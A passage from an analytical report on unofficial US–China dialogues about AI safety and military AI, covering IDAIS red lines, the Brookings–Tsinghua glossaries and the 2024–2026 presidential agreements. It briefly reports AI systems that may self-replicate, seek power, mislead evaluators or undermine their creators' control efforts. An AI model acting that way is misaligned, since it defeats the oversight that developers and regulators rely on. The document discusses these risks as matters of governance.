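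The scientists first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, just before the British summit. They called for coordinated work on safety research and governance, so that uncontrolled development would not pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". They became much more specific in Beijing the following March. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five limits:

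- No AI system should have the ability to copy itself, or to make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and assist.
- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
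- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The last limit protects the others, since a test is worthless if the system can fool the testers. But some limits are harder to apply than others. An evaluator can at least try to measure whether a system can copy itself, while two evaluators could easily disagree about whether it has gained influence "unduly".

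To enforce the limits, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. The day after they settled the text, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.ai, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, though this did not commit their government to anything.

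In Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to the institutions that AI safety would need. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that national safety authorities report incidents to each other and prepare joint emergency plans. Developers whose models crossed an early-warning threshold would have to give independent auditors a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the system is safe. The signatories also called for research into ways for one state to check another's safety claims without exposing secrets. In doing so, they acknowledged an important gap in their Beijing plan, which depended on checks that nobody yet knew how to carry out between rivals.

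When the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, they wrote that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They again asked for red lines, this time ones that an international body could help verify, and for research into systems that are safe by design. More than 20 experts signed, according to TMTPost.

The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about people who use AI to attack others. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), an account from the Tsinghua institute that Zhang founded, the participants expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to make a legally binding agreement on the levels of capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release.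 Trusted defenders would get early access to the model so they could fix weaknesses before its public release. The signatories also proposed compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which INHR's group had recommended a few months earlier.

In the 2024 Beijing text, the scientists argued that no AI should be able to launch seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. In 2026 they described models that could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and concentrated on who should have access to them. They did not say that anyone had crossed the 2024 line, but restricting access to a dangerous ability is a fallback for people who had hoped that developers would never build it.

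### Publicity and discretion

Publicity suits these scientists because their influence comes mostly from their reputations. When Hinton and Yao publicly sign the same statement, politicians find it harder to argue that only Westerners worry about losing control of AI, or that Chinese scientists would never accept limits. The Venice statement also appeared in the magazine Noema, and the Shanghai meeting took place alongside China's World AI Conference, as AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* noted. Pugwash's founders had used the same method with their manifesto in 1955.

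HD's participants would lose more than the scientists by signing public statements, because they could no longer disown an idea and serving officials might stay away. Famous signatures would also add little to the details of an incident procedure. But keeping the talks private makes HD's results hard to judge, and its draft code of conduct cannot influence people who have never seen it. Each group also uses some of the other's method. The scientists talk to officials in private, and HD published a summary of its China–Europe talks.

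| | HD | Brookings–Tsinghua | Shaikh Group | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor | HD, with CISS for the China–Europe talks | Brookings and CISS | Shaikh Group | Safe AI Forum, usually with local partners |
| Participants | Experts and former officials; serving officials in some talks | American and Chinese security and technology experts, including retired officers | Staff of three Western AI companies; experts from Tsinghua and Chinese state institutions | Computer scientists, governance experts and some company staff |
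| Subject | Military AI, especially escalation and decision-support systems | Military AI, with some discussion of frontier AI | Safety of frontier AI | Loss of control and catastrophic misuse of frontier AI |
| Publicity | Short summaries; few names | Private for the first few years, then glossaries and public events | Secret until a newspaper report | Public statements with named signatories |
| Product | Draft code of conduct; proposed confidence-building measures | Parallel glossaries, war games and signed proposals | No known public text | Five statements |
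| Link to officials | Officials attend some talks | Former officials take part; CISS does research for ministries | Organisers briefed three governments | Scientists present some statements to officials |

### The reliance on Tsinghua

Tsinghua University supplies some or much of the Chinese side in all four channels. CISS is the partner of both HD and Brookings, and Tsinghua experts went to the Shaikh Group's meetings. Two of the four founders of the scientists' dialogues work at the university, and at least five of the Venice signatories held posts there. Some people have also taken part in more than one channel. Li Qiang, a military lawyer who took part in HD's first discussion with CISS, is also on the team that meets Brookings. Fu Ying, who helped start the Brookings dialogue, signed the scientists' statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

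This has advantages. CISS staff who have compared definitions with Americans for years do not have to start again when HD brings Europeans. An idea from one dialogue can reach another quickly, and foreign hosts know that CISS has contacts in Chinese ministries. Building enough trust for people to speak freely also takes a long time, and few Chinese institutions have had as much practice as CISS.

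But foreigners who hear from the same circle of people in several dialogues may mistake that circle's agreement for wide agreement in China. Serving officers, security agencies and the largest AI companies might hold quite different views. The channels could also fail together, since HD and Brookings would both lose Tsinghua as a partner if Beijing told the university to stop or Washington restricted contact with it.

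CISS reduces the first risk by recruiting from elsewhere. Its team for the Brookings talks includes scholars from Peking University, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations and the Beijing Institute of Technology. The Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have served as local hosts for the scientists. Other dialogues have no Tsinghua convenor. In October 2025 an American non-profit and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital economy talks in Beijing, where former officials and experts discussed AI and semiconductors, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). A host with business connections might reach companies that CISS does not, but it would probably contribute less to a discussion of naval incidents.

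## Whether the talks change what governments and companies do

Supporters of unofficial talks cite two agreements between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. In November 2023 they agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI, and a year later they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. An American participant in one dialogue credits Track II with the first agreement, and Colin Kahl has linked the Brookings–Tsinghua talks to the second. HD was not directly involved in either case, but it also relies on experts who carry ideas home from private meetings, and it shares its main Chinese partner with Brookings, so the two cases are a reasonable guide to what its talks could achieve.

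### How AI reached the agenda in 2023

A participant in the Thailand meeting of May 2024 told DefenseScoop anonymously that AI probably would not have been among the seven results of the presidents' meeting in California without Track II. Officials have to feel comfortable with a complicated subject before they recommend it to a leader, and unofficial talks had given them time to get used to AI. Former officials also told their old colleagues about the meetings, sometimes "over a beer".

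The timing is consistent with the talks having prompted the presidents to discuss AI, but it fits at least as well with their staffs not needing a scholar to suggest the subject. The participant's group had taken up AI around 2018 and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019, so officials had heard about such talks for several years before the summit in mid-November 2023. But OpenAI had also released ChatGPT a year before the summit. Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, and two days later the American and Chinese governments both signed a declaration at Britain's AI safety summit that recognised a risk of catastrophic harm.

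The White House summary of the meeting recorded the plan for government talks on advanced AI but did not mention any unofficial dialogue. This is only weak evidence that unofficial dialogue had no influence, since such summaries rarely credit outsiders. The unofficial talks may well have made officials less nervous about AI. However, the stronger claim that the presidents would otherwise have left AI out of the meeting rests on the word of one unnamed person who had put years into the work. The presidents also agreed only to hold talks, which is a very small commitment.

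### The failed talks in Geneva

The conversation took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Ryan Hass, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda.

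This is awkward for supporters of Track II, because the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had spent more than four years identifying where the two sides misunderstood each other. If officials had learned from that work, they should at least have known what the other delegation was coming to discuss. Perhaps the findings never reached the people who planned the meeting. Or perhaps the Chinese government understood the American agenda and preferred its own, in which case better preparation would have revealed the disagreement earlier but not resolved it.

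### The statement on nuclear weapons

Six months later in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Kahl said that keeping humans in control of nuclear launches was an area of agreement that had "come to light" in the dialogue. He was proud that the presidents had since "endorsed this principle", but he did not say that they had taken it from the dialogue. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation paid for the talks, went further and said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

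The glossaries appeared in August 2024, three months before the statement, so the timing is consistent with Forrest's account. But the two glossaries define human control differently, so they could hardly have been the source of a sentence that both presidents endorsed.

Human control was also already American policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. Since the American experts were discussing a principle their government already promoted, it is China's acceptance that needs explaining.

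*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a 2026 article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, attributes the nuclear agreement to the official talks in Geneva. That seems hard to reconcile with Hass's description of the talks, although a bad first meeting can still begin a useful negotiation. The unofficial talks might have helped too, since the experts at CISS could have told Chinese officials that the Americans were serious about the proposal. This is a guess, and confirming it would require a Chinese official's account or an internal document.

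Both governments probably gave up little by making the agreement, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles. The agreement also leaves open how far AI may go in warning of an attack or recommending a response. Sun Chenghao of CISS thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. In May 2026 he proposed that the two countries agree on more detailed red lines, and that Britain, France and Russia join the basic commitment.

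### Declarations on military AI

Governments have also tried to agree on rules for military AI as a whole, at a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. In The Hague in 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more practical "Blueprint for Action". China sent a delegation but refused to sign.

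HD had run exercises before four of the five regional consultations for that summit, so the blueprint is the official text most clearly connected to its work. The exercises did not bring in China, but they may have helped officials from smaller countries think through the problems, which they had few other chances to do.

The third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, won less support. Thirty-five of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, but the United States and China did not. The American government had changed since the previous summit, but American experts had learned nothing in that time that made the rules look less sensible.

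### What came of the 2026 agreement

The next opening came from the presidents. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a few days later the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

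The first session took place about four months later, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had announced it. HD's contacts, and those of CISS, are mostly in foreign policy and defence, so it is harder for them to get an idea about incidents at sea to the negotiators if treasury and commerce officials run the talks.

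During Xi's visit to Washington later in September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November. They also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House announced that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese announcement of the same day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still called it AI.

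The incident channel closely resembles what HD's partners had been asking for. HD and CISS's April 2026 summary of the China–Europe dialogues recommended quick communication about incidents. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian of CISS called for a way to communicate about AI incidents and warned that one side might mistake a malfunction for an attack. Four months later the governments agreed to build one. The timing fits the idea that the talks had influence better than in either of the older cases, and CISS could reach Chinese officials through few intermediaries.

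Still, a hotline is an obvious idea for anyone who remembers the Cold War, and Berkowitz reported that Bessent had focused on one in the meetings before the summit. Bessent was mainly worried about hackers and terrorists getting powerful models, whereas HD's experts had been thinking about a navy firing on the wrong vessel. The two governments may have come to the same idea for different reasons.

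They also left open the same questions as the experts had. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what one side would tell the other. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

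Bessent set out larger plans in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides expected to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. Trump had been less eager, saying in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the next day they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human taking part. If China shares that understanding, the agreement extends the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to conventional war, which is HD's main subject.

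It is not clear that China does. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi asked for AI to remain "under human control" and does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. "Involved" is also a weaker term than "in control", since it covers an officer who presses "confirm" because the software labelled a fishing boat hostile. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have spent years on this difference, so officials who want to turn the Shenzhen understanding into a rule could start from their work.

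Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions the AI dialogue round that the governments had planned for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Influence through people

Unofficial talks may also have a slower effect, by shaping the people who later run institutions. In February 2025 a group of Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which deals with other countries' AI safety institutes on China's behalf. Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, who had both signed the scientists' statements, were among the prominent figures behind it. They already knew many of their foreign counterparts and understood their concerns.

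The talks may also have influenced AI laboratories. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has hosted the scientists' dialogues, developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results resembled his company's. Singer believes the Chinese side now takes such risks much more seriously than it did in 2024.

It is hard to say how much of this the dialogues caused. Organisers invited Yao and Fu because they had long been eminent. Researchers in Shanghai can read foreign safety papers without meeting the people who wrote them. The dialogues probably made cooperation quicker and friendlier, but these people might have built the same institutions anyway.

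### Objections to Track II and the replies

R. David Edelman, a former US official on the Brookings team, told Hass in the Brookings podcast that these meetings are valuable partly because nobody in them can promise anything, a limit that critics complain about. Participants can try out policy ideas, he said, while their governments keep "total deniability". Edelman had worked on similar terms in a UN group of experts on cybersecurity, and governments could adopt some of its conclusions or none. He added that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies, so they depend on outsiders to do some of the thinking.

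The defence is persuasive up to a point, and it fits HD's draft code, which no government could have discussed so freely. But deniability also lets a government adopt an idea without crediting anyone, and the experts then have no proof that they made a difference.

Edelman's argument also does not help with verification. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, said at the webinar that when states agreed on responsible behaviour in cyberspace, they lacked the technology to check compliance, so they ended up accusing each other of breaking the rules. Lu would rather begin with technical safety, where interests overlap because no government wants an AI system out of control. HD's China–Europe group made the same choice when it put bias and unreliability first. This postpones verification but gives the two sides useful work in the meantime.

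A second doubt is about whom the participants speak for. If their views differ from their government's, they may mislead the other side, as the American scientists misled Khrushchev in 1962, but if the views are the same, the other side could have read them in an official statement. Xiao Qian answered that scholars should prepare the ground on subjects that governments are not yet ready to discuss.

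Some evidence suggests that the Chinese experts do more than recite a position. At the webinar they disagreed about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking. Lu doubted that current methods would lead to it, while Xiao said that the question was fiercely debated in China. Their disagreement was about technology, though, not about either country's armed forces.

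The American participants in the INHR–CNAS talks assume that someone is spying on them, and accept it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former US officials' argument that talks on AI safety also benefit Washington by showing it China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were defending official talks, but the argument applies at least as well to unofficial ones. Making it publicly could backfire, because Chinese officials can read it too and may send people who reveal less. Singer proposes clear limits on what the two countries share. They could compare how they organise attempts to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts that extract sensitive data or the biological knowledge that would make a model more dangerous.

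The political climate affects every channel. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' doubts about how long the détente would last. Edelman replies that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has always depended on mutual interest rather than trust. The dates support him, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams continued to meet between May 2024 and September 2026, while the two governments held no dialogue on AI. Hass has found that progress is "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. HD's talks with CISS have some extra protection because they involve Europeans, so a quarrel between Washington and Beijing need not stop them.

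Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings dialogue, said that staying out of public view for the first few years took pressure off the teams, and that dinners and private conversations built trust. He is probably right, but secrecy also means that most of what outsiders know about the benefits comes from people who organise, fund or attend the talks. HD publishes the number of officials it has reached, but this measures attendance rather than what any of them did differently afterwards.

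### Companies and the limits of diplomacy

Governments owned the nuclear weapons that the Pugwash scientists discussed, but companies build frontier AI. Edelman pointed out that "there is no state monopoly" on the technology, and that UN diplomats generally use "intergovernmental" to mean that companies and civil society are not invited. A treaty could bind companies through national law, but until one does, developers decide most of what happens in their own laboratories.

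This makes attendance important. Chinese developers are only months behind the leading American ones, so a limit that only American companies observed would soon lose much of its effect. American executives could also cite Chinese competition as a reason not to observe it. Bessent made a similar argument after Shenzhen, saying that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. When the big Chinese companies missed the Shaikh Group's meetings, the Western researchers lost the chance to hear from the people whose plans worried them most.

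The talks may influence Chinese companies indirectly. Chinese developers must register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, so a professor who persuades a regulator may eventually affect what Tencent does. Singer wants the US government to work closely with American companies when it prepares for talks with China, because they know the models best and can warn officials before a discussion gives away trade secrets. He also cautions that the companies have their own interests.

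Unofficial talks are harder to connect with company promises. The best-known promises came from a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, which was separate from the military meeting. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks within limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, which had all sent people to the Shaikh Group's meetings the year before, signed. But Google, which had only received a briefing, and a dozen others signed too, so attendance at the Geneva meetings does not explain which companies made the promise.

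HD's focus on military AI makes the problem a little easier, because a defence ministry that buys a decision-support system can write testing requirements or an incident procedure into the contract. The ministry has much less power over a general-purpose model that a company sells to everyone, and armed forces increasingly want to use those models too.
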